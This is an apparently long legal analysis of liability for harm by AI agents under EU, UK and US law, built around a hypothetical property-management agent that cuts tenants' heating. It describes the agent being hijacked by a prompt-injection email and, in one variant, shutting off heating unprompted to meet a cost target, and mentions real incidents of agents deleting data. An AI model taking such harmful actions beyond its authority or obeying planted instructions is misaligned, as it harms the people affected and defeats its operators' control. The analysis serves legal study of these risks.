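Critics disagree about whether the government is asking for too much power or too little. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argues that the new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that a House of Lords committee complained in November that the bill as a whole falls short of the necessary security standards. Both could be right, since a power to investigate AI companies does not set a security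 standard for the businesses that use their agents. The secondary legislation could set one, but rules to protect essential services would still not cover most property managers.

In January 2025 the UK government published a more detailed but voluntary code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI, with 13 principles covering a system's whole life. ETSI, a European standards body, then turned the code into a technical specification and later a European standard, EN 304 223. The code covers developers and system operators, so it applies to both the software firm and the property manager.

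Under the code, an AI system should have only the permissions it needs on other systems to do its job, and someone should assess the risks of granting them. Following that advice would have kept the agent out of the other customers' bookings in variants A and B. The code also calls for monitoring and logs, and it recognises "affected entities", people and technologies that an AI system affects even if they never use it.

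Nobody can sue for a breach of the code itself. The code may still help a victim in a negligence case, because a company that ignored published, inexpensive advice would find it harder to claim that it took reasonable care.

### The US Federal Trade Commission

The US has no general federal law on the security of software or personal data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) partly fills this gap by enforcing Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

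A federal appeals court accepted this use of Section 5 in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). Hackers had broken into the hotel company's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and, according to the FTC, stole data on more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. Wyndham objected that criminals had caused the harm, but the court held that a company can still be responsible if its conduct made the harm foreseeable. The same reasoning would apply to a deployer if an outsider hijacks its agent.

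Three years later, in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court limited what the FTC can order. An employee of a medical laboratory had installed file-sharing software that exposed data on about 9,300 people, and the FTC ordered the laboratory to set up a reasonable security programme. The court threw out the order because it did not specify what the laboratory had to do or stop doing. An order requiring a company to keep its agents "reasonably secure" might fail for the same reason, whereas one that prohibited the agents from lowering the heating below a set temperature would be much easier to enforce.

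Section 5 does not require proof that the company intended harm, so it could also cover variant B. The FTC would focus on the manager's decision to give an agent control of the heating without a minimum temperature. The tenants could not reasonably avoid the injury, and small savings on heating would hardly outweigh it. Section 5 might protect the contractor too, because the FTC has long treated small businesses as consumers in some cases, though usually when they were buyers.

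FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson has rejected the idea that companies can blame their agents. On September 25, 2026, he compared an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it to do, Zweifel-Keegan reports. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) applies the remarks to businesses that use agents as well as to the companies that develop them.

The comparison fits variant C best, because there an employee ordered the harm. In variant B, the manager told the agent to reduce spending, but nobody told it to leave tenants in the cold, so the FTC would need to show that giving the agent that order without limits was itself unfair.

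Ferguson also suggested that developers should be liable when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that lead to hacks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC then opened an industry-wide investigation and planned to compel testimony from executives at leading AI developers and at METR. SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the investigation but gave no details.

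Zweifel-Keegan infers from Ferguson's comments on audit trails that companies will in effect need tamper-proof logs of who authorised each task and with what permissions. Keeping such logs is sensible, but Ferguson made the comments in a speech, which is not binding, and no court has adopted that standard. Koenig (2026) reports in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* that Ferguson also told Congress in April that the FTC should not become an overarching regulator of AI.

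The FTC has been more cautious about pursuing companies whose customers misuse a general-purpose tool. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake consumer reviews. Holland & Knight (2026) describe the decision as rejecting overly broad liability for AI tools. The software firm could cite it in variant C, where the manager's employee abused an otherwise useful agent. It would help less in variant A, where the FTC could point to a security weakness in the agent.

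Some experts interviewed for *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) thought the FTC could investigate and fine AI developers by treating agents' hacks as unfair or deceptive. But the FTC generally cannot impose a civil penalty for a first violation of Section 5, although it can seek one if a company later breaks an order. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling also made it slower and harder for the FTC to get refunds for victims.

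Victims cannot sue under Section 5 themselves. Many states have similar consumer laws that allow private claims, but these laws vary widely in who can sue and for what.

### American standards for agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on security specifically for AI agents. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked companies and researchers how to secure them. The request covered prompt injection and models that do harm without any malicious input, for example by pursuing a goal in an unintended way. NIST therefore treated variant B directly as a security problem, whereas most cybersecurity statutes do so only indirectly.

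In February the centre launched an initiative on standards for agents. Another part of NIST proposed work on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are authorised to do. Such standards could help the contractor's system tell a request to cancel the manager's own booking from a request to cancel somebody else's, even though both come from the same login.

NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies. They could still influence an FTC case or a negligence claim by showing which precautions experts considered practical, much as the British code could.

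### Claims by the tenants and the contractor

The table applies the laws to the example, assuming for each that the events took place in its jurisdiction after its duties had begun.

| Law | Who owes the duty? | Variant A: hijacking | Variant B: unprompted misconduct | Direct claim for damages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | The software firm, if it sells a product | Covered | Doubtful | No |
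| NIS2 Directive | Probably neither company | Would be covered at a large heating supplier | Would be covered at a large heating supplier | No |
| GDPR and UK GDPR | The manager, for its tenants' data | Covers data, probably not heating | Covers data, probably not heating | Tenants, for damage from a data breach; probably not the contractor |
| UK bill | Possibly the software firm, if large enough | Possibly covered | Possibly covered | No |
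| UK AI code | Nobody; the code is voluntary | Recommends limited permissions | Recommends limited permissions | No |
| FTC Act | Both companies | Probably covered | Arguably covered | No |

National law may let victims sue for breach of some of these duties. Germany's Civil Code, for example, provides damages, which can include pure economic loss, for breach of a statute meant to protect the victim. The contractor could argue that the Cyber Resilience Act's requirement concerning other devices and networks protects businesses like its own. It would have to persuade a German court that the requirement was meant to protect individual companies and that it covers deleted bookings. English courts ask whether Parliament meant to give victims a private right to sue, which is difficult to show when a statute leaves enforcement to regulators.

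In the EU, consumer organisations can also bring collective actions over breaches of the Cyber Resilience Act that harm consumers' collective interests. They can ask a court to stop the breach, but the rules on collective actions do not create a new right to damages, so the tenants would need a basis for compensation in another law, such as product liability law.

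## Is an agent that can be hijacked a defective product?

In the EU, the tenants' best claim will be against the software firm, under product liability rules that start on 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for certain harm that defective products cause, even if nobody was careless, and it treats software as a product. An agent is probably not defective merely because someone could hijack it, since that is true of every agent, but it probably is defective if one email can make it shut off the heating in 300 flats. The tenants could in principle recover their €80,000, while the contractor could recover none of its €400,000. In Great Britain and much of the US, the tenants would first have to persuade a court that software counts as a product.

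### Who is the manufacturer?

The directive covers software however the customer receives it, so an agent that the manager opens in a browser is a product under the directive, although it might not be one under the Cyber Resilience Act. The directive does not treat information as a product. If the agent had only advised a caretaker to switch off the boilers, the software firm could therefore argue that the harm came from information. That argument fails if the agent switched them off itself.

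A company is a manufacturer if it develops a product, has someone else develop it, or sells it under its own name. The software firm is therefore the heating agent's manufacturer. If it is based outside the EU, the tenants can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

The developer of the underlying model may be liable as the manufacturer of a component, but the tenants would have to show that the model was defective and made the agent defective too. Component manufacturers have a defence if the fault lies in the design of the finished product, and the developer would argue that the software firm should never have let any model control the heating without limits. The tenants therefore have a stronger claim against the software firm, even if the developer has more money.

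Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. A company that builds such a model into a product it sells is liable for the model's defects, but the model's developers are not. This partly settles the case Axios raised of a business that builds an agent on an openly published model. The position is less clear when a commercial developer gives a model away to attract customers. That developer may not be exempt, because supply can be commercial even when it is free.

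### What makes an agent defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that EU or national law requires. Courts look at what the public at large may expect, not at the expectations of one tenant or of the manager. They must consider all the circumstances, and several that the directive lists are important for agents:

- how people can be expected to use the product
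- whether it can learn or acquire new features after its release
- how other products used with it can be expected to affect it
- cybersecurity requirements that are relevant to safety
- when it left the manufacturer's control

Under recital 32, a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective. A tenant could therefore argue that every agent open to prompt injection is defective. The software firm would answer that nobody is entitled to expect a level of safety that no developer can achieve. The tenant's argument has some force because the directive contains no exception for dangers that are impossible to remove, and a manufacturer can decide not to sell a product for a job it cannot do safely. The firm's argument also has some force, because a rule that made every agent on the market defective would not distinguish careful designs from reckless ones.

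A court can avoid this dispute by considering what a hijacked agent can do. The public knows that fraudulent emails sometimes work, but does not expect one to cut off the heating in hundreds of homes during a cold spell. A minimum temperature that the agent could not change would have prevented this cheaply, without any advance in AI. The tenants should base their case mainly on the missing limit, and use the model's vulnerability to hidden instructions to explain why the limit was necessary.

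Courts take instructions into account, but under recital 31 a warning in the firm's manual could not make an otherwise defective product safe. The firm would be in a much better position if it had switched the minimum temperature on by default than if it had only advised customers to set one.

Published hijacking rates could also serve as evidence. If most comparable agents resisted the email that succeeded here, the tenants could argue that the public was entitled to the same protection. However, a product isn't defective just because a better one exists, so the firm would not have to match the most resistant agent on the market.

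The standard also changes over time. If a manufacturer can still update its software, the software remains under its control, and courts judge it by the safety people could expect when that control ended. A firm that runs its agent on its own servers keeps control for as long as customers use it. An agent with good defences in 2026 could therefore become defective by 2028 without any change to its code, if attackers develop new methods and the firm does not respond.

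Variant B, in which nobody attacked the agent, is an easier case under this directive than under the AI Act or cybersecurity law, because the tenants do not have to show that the agent made an "error" or that someone broke into it. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm it causes. The firm could blame the manager's spending target, but it sold the agent to property managers, who can be expected to want lower bills.

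In variant C, an employee deliberately orders the agent to shut off the heating. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, but the recitals' examples are children and a machine operator who loses concentration. Recital 46 also refers to "lawful and readily predictable" behaviour, and endangering tenants out of spite is not lawful. A malicious caretaker can turn off the heating with an ordinary thermostat, and few people would call the thermostat defective. The tenants could reply that software can easily block an order that a thermostat cannot, but variant C is still the weakest of their three cases.

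### How can a tenant prove it?

The tenants have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. That would be difficult for someone who has never seen the agent, so the European Union has several rules to help claimants.

Once the tenants have presented enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible, the court must order the software firm to disclose relevant evidence it holds. This could include the results of the firm's own hijacking tests. The firm may have to compile the material for the case and explain it clearly, but the court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.

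The court must then presume that the agent was defective in any of the following situations:

- The firm fails to disclose the evidence.
- The agent breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

The presumption for breaches of safety requirements lets victims benefit indirectly from the robustness duties in other EU laws. A breach of Article 15 of the AI Act or of the Cyber Resilience Act could help the tenants prove a defect. Recital 46 gives the example of a product without the logging that the law requires. The tenants would still have to show that the requirement was meant to protect them from injury or property damage. Most of these duties do not start until December 2027.

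In technically complex cases, if the tenants would face excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link despite disclosure, they need only show that it is likely. Under Recital 48, which mentions machine learning, claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works. The firm can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive's disclosure rules cover only the two sides in the case, here the tenants and the software firm. They do not cover the deployer, here the manager, which often holds the most useful logs. Those logs would show the planted email and every command the agent gave. Whether the tenants can get them from the manager depends on national procedural law. If the software firm stores the logs on its own servers, it would have to produce them.

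### Which defences can the manufacturer use?

In variant A, the firm could not reduce its liability by blaming the attacker. Under Article 13, a manufacturer owes the injured person the full amount even when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of an outsider who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The tenants must first prove that the agent was defective, but after that it does not matter if the attacker is anonymous or has no money.

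The same rule applies if the manager was careless, for example by giving the agent too much access. The manager is also a third party to the tenants, so the firm must pay them in full and can then try to recover part of the money from the manager under national law. A court can reduce the compensation only if the tenants, or people they are responsible for, were at fault.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they sold the product. This defence is of little use for agents because it does not apply if the defect comes from software, updates or connected digital services that the manufacturer still controls.

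It also does not apply if the defect is a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. The directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, but a firm that could have fixed a dangerous weakness and did not may have to pay for the resulting harm. This changes if the firm supplied an update that the manager never installed, because installation was then outside the firm's control. A firm that runs the agent on its own servers can install the update itself, so it will rarely have this excuse.

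The software firm might also rely on the state-of-the-art defence, which lawyers call the development risk defence. It protects a manufacturer if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. The firm's own knowledge is irrelevant. The defence does not cover a defect that could be discovered but not fixed. Prompt injection has no complete cure, but it is very well known, so the defence should fail in variant A.

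The firm has a slightly better argument in variant B, because it may not have been able to predict that this agent would treat heating as a cost to eliminate. But developers have known since the Hugging Face intrusion that agents sometimes pursue a target by harmful means. Testing the agent with an impossible budget would probably have revealed the problem.

Countries can differ on this defence. Finland excludes it, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it with an exception for genetic engineering, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The same tenant could therefore win in Finland and lose in Germany if the danger was undiscoverable.

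### Which losses count?

Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work.

The tenant who fell ill could claim the €60,000, which includes medical costs and lost income, and possibly compensation for pain if national law provides it. The owners of the ruined belongings could claim the €20,000. This would cover a laptop used for both work and private purposes, but not a tool used only for a tenant's trade. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that claimants no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage.

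The contractor's claim fails on several grounds. It is a company, it lost income without suffering injury or property damage, and any data the agent deleted was business data. Even a self-employed plumber with the same loss would have no claim. The directive therefore covers at most a sixth of the €480,000 in the example.

Most of the real incidents would also fall outside the directive. PocketOS lost a business database, and Hugging Face is a company. The Australian who lost a place in a fitness class suffered no injury or damage of a kind the directive lists. Stolen money is not covered either, so a person whose account is emptied by an agent has no claim under the directive, though the loss may be greater than that of someone who can claim for a ruined carpet. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with a warning by the bank JPMorgan Chase in October that customers who give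 an agent their login details will bear the resulting losses.

### When does the deployer become liable?

A company that only buys and uses an agent is not its manufacturer. The property manager would therefore not normally be liable under the directive, although it might be liable under national law for negligence or for its employee's wrongdoing. There are three exceptions.

The first concerns companies that build agents for their own use, which the definition of a manufacturer expressly includes. Such a company could try to argue that it never placed the product on the market, but the defence also requires it to prove that it did not put the product into service. Putting a product into service means using it for the first time in the EU in the course of business, as a bank does when it builds an agent and uses it to deal with customers.

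Januschewsky argues instead that people who use software only inside their own business do not become manufacturers. This is right for one of Januschewsky's examples, a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT. It is doubtful for software that a business develops itself, because the directive's definition does not depend on a sale. A company might argue that the rule was never meant for office software, since the recitals' examples of first use are lifts, machinery and medical devices, but the text contains no such limit.

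A deployer also becomes a manufacturer if it presents the agent as its own by putting its name on it. The manager would run this risk if it put its own logo on an app built by another company and gave that app to tenants.

Finally, a deployer that substantially modifies an agent outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. Unless product safety law sets another threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the danger or creates a new one. Suppose the software firm had sold the agent only for answering email, and the manager had connected it to the boilers. That would change the agent's purpose and create a new danger. The firm would not have consented to the connection merely because it was technically possible.

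The manager could reply that giving software a new login is ordinary use, not a modification. That argument is reasonable if the firm advertised that the agent could work with any system. Setting a spending target, or connecting the agent to heating controls that the firm expressly supports, would almost certainly not make the manager a manufacturer.

### When and where do the rules apply?

The directive covers products that first reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. Reed Smith reports that a correction moved the start date one day earlier. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software, so lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software.

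Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older agent under the new rules. Recital 40 extends the same principle to changes caused by an AI system's continuous learning. Replacing the agent's underlying model might therefore bring the agent under them too, unless the firm had foreseen such replacements in its original risk assessment and the new model was no more dangerous.

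National parliaments have to turn the directive into law, and many are late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an earlier stage and five with no known progress. Germany has since finished too, passing its law on 8 October and publishing it on 27 October. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November but had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

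The delays matter because a directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties. An Austrian court would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but it could not apply the directive itself against the software firm. Victims might be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay, but that would be a slower and less certain way to recover €80,000.

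### Great Britain and Northern Ireland

The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 implemented the old EU directive and remains in force. It makes producers strictly liable for injury and damage to private property, but it does not cover the contractor's loss of business.

The tenants' main difficulty is that the Act defines products as goods or electricity and does not mention software. In *Computer Associates v The Software Incubator* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that software supplied electronically was not "goods" under a law on commercial agents. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice reached the opposite conclusion about the EU rules underlying that law. Neither ruling concerned the 1987 Act, so whether it covers software remains open.

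The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers, considered AI liability in a non-binding statement in 2026. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's summary, the taskforce's view is that strict product liability is probably relevant only where AI is part of a physical product, such as a household appliance. On that view, the tenants might have a claim if the agent was built into a thermostat, but not if the manager subscribed to the same agent online. That distinction is hard to justify, because the heating would go off the same way in both cases.

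Even if a court accepted that the agent was a product, the firm could escape liability by proving that the defect did not exist when it supplied the agent. The 1987 Act has no equivalent of the EU's rule on later updates.

The Law Commission, which recommends law reforms for England and Wales, is reviewing the Act. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describe the Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the review covers which products the Act should include, who should be liable and who should have to prove what. The Law Commission published its consultation paper on 8 October 2026. The proposals in the Law Commission's *Product liability* include keeping the existing defences but updating them for digital products, and restarting the time limit for claims when a producer substantially modifies a product.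 Parliament would have to change the law for the proposals to take effect.

The government may go further on security. Martin (2026) reports in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that it promised in the October budget to consult next year on who should be liable for such breaches. The government has not said whether victims would be able to sue.

Northern Ireland is different because of its post-Brexit arrangements with the EU. It will have to implement the new directive, according to CMS's *Product Liability Reform in the UK*. A tenant in Belfast could then have a strict liability claim for a faulty agent that a tenant in Liverpool might not have.

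### The United States

American product liability is mainly state law. Many states treat a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable danger and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Others also consider what an ordinary consumer would expect. A manufacturer may be liable for failing to warn adequately, too.

The minimum temperature is again the tenants' best argument, because it is a cheap alternative design. In practice, this test is close to negligence, even where courts call the liability strict. A warning to the manager might help less, since the tenants would never see it, and courts often expect a manufacturer to remove a serious danger rather than warn about it if removing it is reasonably easy. The tenants did not buy the agent, but American courts generally let injured bystanders sue.

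Courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court applying New Jersey law held that an algorithm for assessing the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product. The claimant's son was killed by a man whom a court had released after using the algorithm.

By contrast, a federal judge in Florida refused in May 2025 to dismiss most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily, took his own life. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged manufacturer of a component.

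That reasoning should help people harmed by agents. Character Technologies argued that its chatbots' output was protected speech, but the judge was not prepared to accept this at such an early stage. The argument would be even harder to make about a command that shuts off a boiler. The claim against Google also suggests that a model developer could be sued over an agent that another company built.

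The ruling, however, was a trial court's decision on whether the case could proceed, and it does not bind other courts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the decision. Other claimants have sued AI companies over chatbots since then, but those cases mostly concern conversations with vulnerable users, and an agent's unauthorised actions raise different questions about causation.

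Misuse by others is a more important defence in the US than in the EU. Manufacturers generally remain liable for misuse they could foresee, but an unforeseeable crime can break the causal link. Courts have also often refused to hold manufacturers liable for crimes committed with products that worked as designed, such as handguns. These rulings would help the software firm in variant C, where the agent did what its authorised user told it to do. They should help less in variant A, where the agent was hijacked. A hijacked agent resembles a lock that a burglar opens with a paper clip, because both products fail to resist a crime their makers could foresee.

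The contractor would usually fail here too, because most states do not allow product liability claims for purely financial losses.

| Claim against the software firm | EU directive | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants, variant A (hijacking) | Good | Doubtful, because the agent is only software | Arguable, depending on the state |
| Tenants, variant B (unprompted misconduct) | Good | Doubtful, because the agent is only software | Arguable, depending on the state |
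| Tenants, variant C (insider misuse) | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Contractor, all variants | None | None | Usually none |

The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would remove the doubt about whether AI software is a product by classifying AI systems as products. It would also allow claims against companies whose systems cause harm. Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025) presents the bill mainly as a way to protect children and consumers from chatbots. Classifying agents as products would help the tenants past the first obstacle, but they would still have to show what was wrong with this agent. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it.

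### Should the EU revive the AI Liability Directive?

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove without making anyone strictly liable. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault caused the AI's harmful output. Both individuals and companies could have used these rules to claim for any type of loss that national law compensates.

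The Commission decided in February 2025 to withdraw the proposal, citing a lack of agreement and calls for simpler digital rules (Sasdelli, *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*). Technology companies argued that the new product liability rules already covered the issue (Euronews, 2025). One Liberal member of the European Parliament called the proposal unnecessary because nobody had identified a case that existing law did not cover (Agence Europe, *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*). Axel Voss, the German conservative responsible for the proposal in Parliament, replied that companies faced 27 different national liability laws and would benefit from a common one.

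The agent incidents of 2026 reopened the dispute. In a debate on 22 October, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules and the centre-right opposed them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, said that withdrawing the directive had been a mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted AI companies to be liable just as the maker of an exploding phone charger is, and wanted the law to cover testing and development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

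Arba Kokalari, the Swedish centre-right MEP who led Parliament's work on the July amendments to the AI Act, argued that the Act, parts of which have yet to take effect, already gives Europe a full set of rules. Jahangir reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has also said the Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

Opponents of another law have a good argument about timing. The new product liability rules do not yet apply, no court has applied them to an agent, and another law would add costs for companies still preparing for the existing rules. But the AI Act gives victims no right to damages. The argument that product liability already covers the problem is convincing for the tenants but wrong for the contractor, whose €400,000 falls entirely outside those rules.

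Reviving the 2022 proposal would only partly fix this. It could have helped the contractor prove fault, but it would not have required national courts to compensate purely financial losses. It would also have left the contractor without a claim if everyone had taken reasonable care. The European Parliament's research service suggested broader changes in 2024, including a mix of fault-based and strict liability and a general regulation on software, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. To cover the contractor, a new law would have to explicitly include business victims and financial losses. Legislators would then have to decide how to stop one faulty agent from exposing its manufacturer to claims from thousands of companies.

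## When is a deployer negligent, or liable as if the agent were an employee?

A deployer is negligent if it gives an agent the power to harm people, omits a reasonable precaution, and someone suffers injury or property damage as a result. It is not liable for the agent as an employer is for an employee, because neither English nor American law treats software as someone who can commit a wrong. The tenants therefore have a good negligence claim against the property manager if the agent cut off the heating unprompted, and a fairly good one if an outsider hijacked the agent. The contractor's €400,000 is pure economic loss. English courts rarely compensate such loss in negligence, and German and American courts do so only in limited circumstances.

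### Why nobody is vicariously liable for software

An employer is vicariously liable for a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence) that an employee commits in the course of the job. The employer is liable even if it chose and supervised the employee carefully.

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* considers whether the same rule could apply to AI. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted this legal statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which published it in July 2026. It covers harm that nobody intended. According to Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, it leaves out data protection and the economic torts, which include some kinds of deliberate interference with a business. The statement is not binding, but Mishcon de Reya predicts in *AI and liability* (2026) that judges will find it persuasive.

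The Taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system. A system is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort, so there is no liability to pass on to its owner. A company can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. If one of the manager's staff connected the agent to the boilers without setting a minimum temperature, when a careful person would have set one, the manager would be liable for that mistake. This leaves a gap in liability when the agent does harm even though everyone involved took reasonable care.

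In a few relationships, English law closes most of that gap. A hospital owes its patients a non-delegable duty, so it remains responsible for their care even when it hands part of the work to someone else. The Taskforce gives the example of a hospital trust whose AI diagnostic tool has a defect. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) explains that the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the tool's developer, although it can seek a contribution from the developer. On Mishcon de Reya's reading, the trust is liable even if it used the tool carefully. That may go slightly too far, because the Supreme Court's test in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) requires negligence by whoever did the delegated work. A patient might therefore still lose if the developer had been careful too.

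The tenants probably cannot rely on a non-delegable duty, because such duties are rare and mainly protect people in someone else's care, such as patients, pupils and prisoners. A care home that let an agent run its heating would be much more exposed to liability than the manager of 300 ordinary flats.

### Would it help victims to treat an agent as an employee?

Even if Parliament extended vicarious liability to AI agents, the rule would have limits, because employers are not liable for everything their employees do. *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020), a UK Supreme Court case, concerned a data leak by Andrew Skelton, a senior auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons who resented a warning for minor misconduct. In November 2013 the company gave him payroll data on about 126,000 employees to pass on to its external auditors. He did so but kept a copy, and in January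 2014 he published the details of nearly 99,000 colleagues online. More than 9,000 current and former employees sued Morrisons.

Two lower courts held Morrisons vicariously liable, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed them. For an employer to be liable, the employee's wrong must be so closely connected with what he was authorised to do that it can fairly count as part of his ordinary work. Skelton's job had given him access to the data, but that was not enough. The court considered whether he was furthering his employer's business, "however misguidedly", or only his own ends, and he was pursuing a vendetta against the company. The court contrasted an earlier case in which a petrol station attendant assaulted a customer while ordering him to stay away from the premises. That employer was liable because the attendant was purporting to act on its business.

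An agent has no grudges or private life to act on, so an equivalent rule would make deployers liable for most unprompted misconduct. In variant B, the agent shut off the heating to meet the manager's own spending target, which is a very clear case of misguidedly furthering the employer's business. Under that rule, the tenants would win without having to show that anyone working for the manager had been careless.

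Variant A is harder. The agent served an outsider, but it resembles an employee who falls for a fraudulent email more than one who pursues a vendetta. A court would then have to decide whether falling for the email was a tort, which depends on whether the agent is compared with a careful human or with other agents. A careful human caretaker would not shut off the heating in 300 flats because a stranger told them to by email, so the agent was careless by human standards. It may not have been careless compared with other agents, since many of them might have obeyed the same email.

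In variant C the wrongdoer is a human employee, so *Morrison* applies directly. If he ordered the shutdown to reduce the manager's costs, the manager is liable for his act. If he did it to spite the tenants or embarrass his boss, the harm to the tenants is the same, but the manager is probably not liable.

The tenants could still sue the manager for its own carelessness. In *Attorney General of the British Virgin Islands v Hartwell* (2004), a police officer abandoned his post and fired his service revolver in a bar out of jealousy, injuring a bystander. The government was not vicariously liable, but the Privy Council held it liable in negligence for entrusting a gun to an officer it had reason to distrust. A manager that gave control of every boiler to an employee who had already threatened tenants could be liable for the same reason. American lawyers call a similar claim negligent supervision.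 *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) distinguishes it from vicarious liability because the employer is itself at fault.

### American agency law and *Mobley v. Workday*

American law has the same starting point. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the rules on people who act for others, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. A program therefore cannot be an "agent" in the legal sense, whatever its sellers call it, and a deployer cannot present it as a separate party. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, a Canadian tribunal took a similar view when an airline argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal held the airline liable for what the chatbot had told a customer about fares. But the user of a tool is not automatically liable for every accident with it, so an injured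 person will usually still have to prove negligence.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and got none of them. He sued Workday, not the employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let some of his discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' "agent", a term used in the federal employment statutes.

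Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, identifies the agent in Judge Lin's reasoning as Workday itself, the company to which employers delegated part of their hiring. This is more accurate than Frankfurt Kurnit's account, in which the judge reasoned that Workday's tools could function as the employer's agent. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that in June 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that its liability as an agent under California's employment law depended on its customers' liability. Workday would be liable directly, for its own part in the hiring.

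The case could therefore make a software supplier liable for discrimination along with its customers, but it does not make a deployer liable for software as if it were staff. It also rests on statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents, and no such statute covers heating. Chang's analysis of control is more widely useful. Employers cannot inspect or supervise Workday's rules, so Workday could argue that it is an independent contractor. Chang answers that control in agency law means the right to control, and that an employer keeps that right as long as it can switch features off, override results or end the contract.

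Some proposals would hold deployers liable for their AI agents as employers are for their employees. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) warns that an employer's liability depends on control, so a company could profit from an agent's independence and then cite that independence to avoid paying damages. That defence would be much weaker if the right to control the agent were enough for liability, because a deployer can revoke the agent's credentials at any time.

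In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Kolt suggests a new rule modelled on a principal's liability for a human agent. Companies that design, deploy or supervise AI agents would be liable, but only for foreseeable harm. That limit brings the rule closer to negligence, although victims might no longer have to identify the precaution the company failed to take. In the published version, Kolt (2026) also doubts that monitoring and incentives designed for people will work on agents that act very fast and whose decisions nobody can interpret. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues against applying agency law directly to software and instead uses it as a list of harms for engineers to design against.

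### When must a deployer guard against a stranger's wrongdoing?

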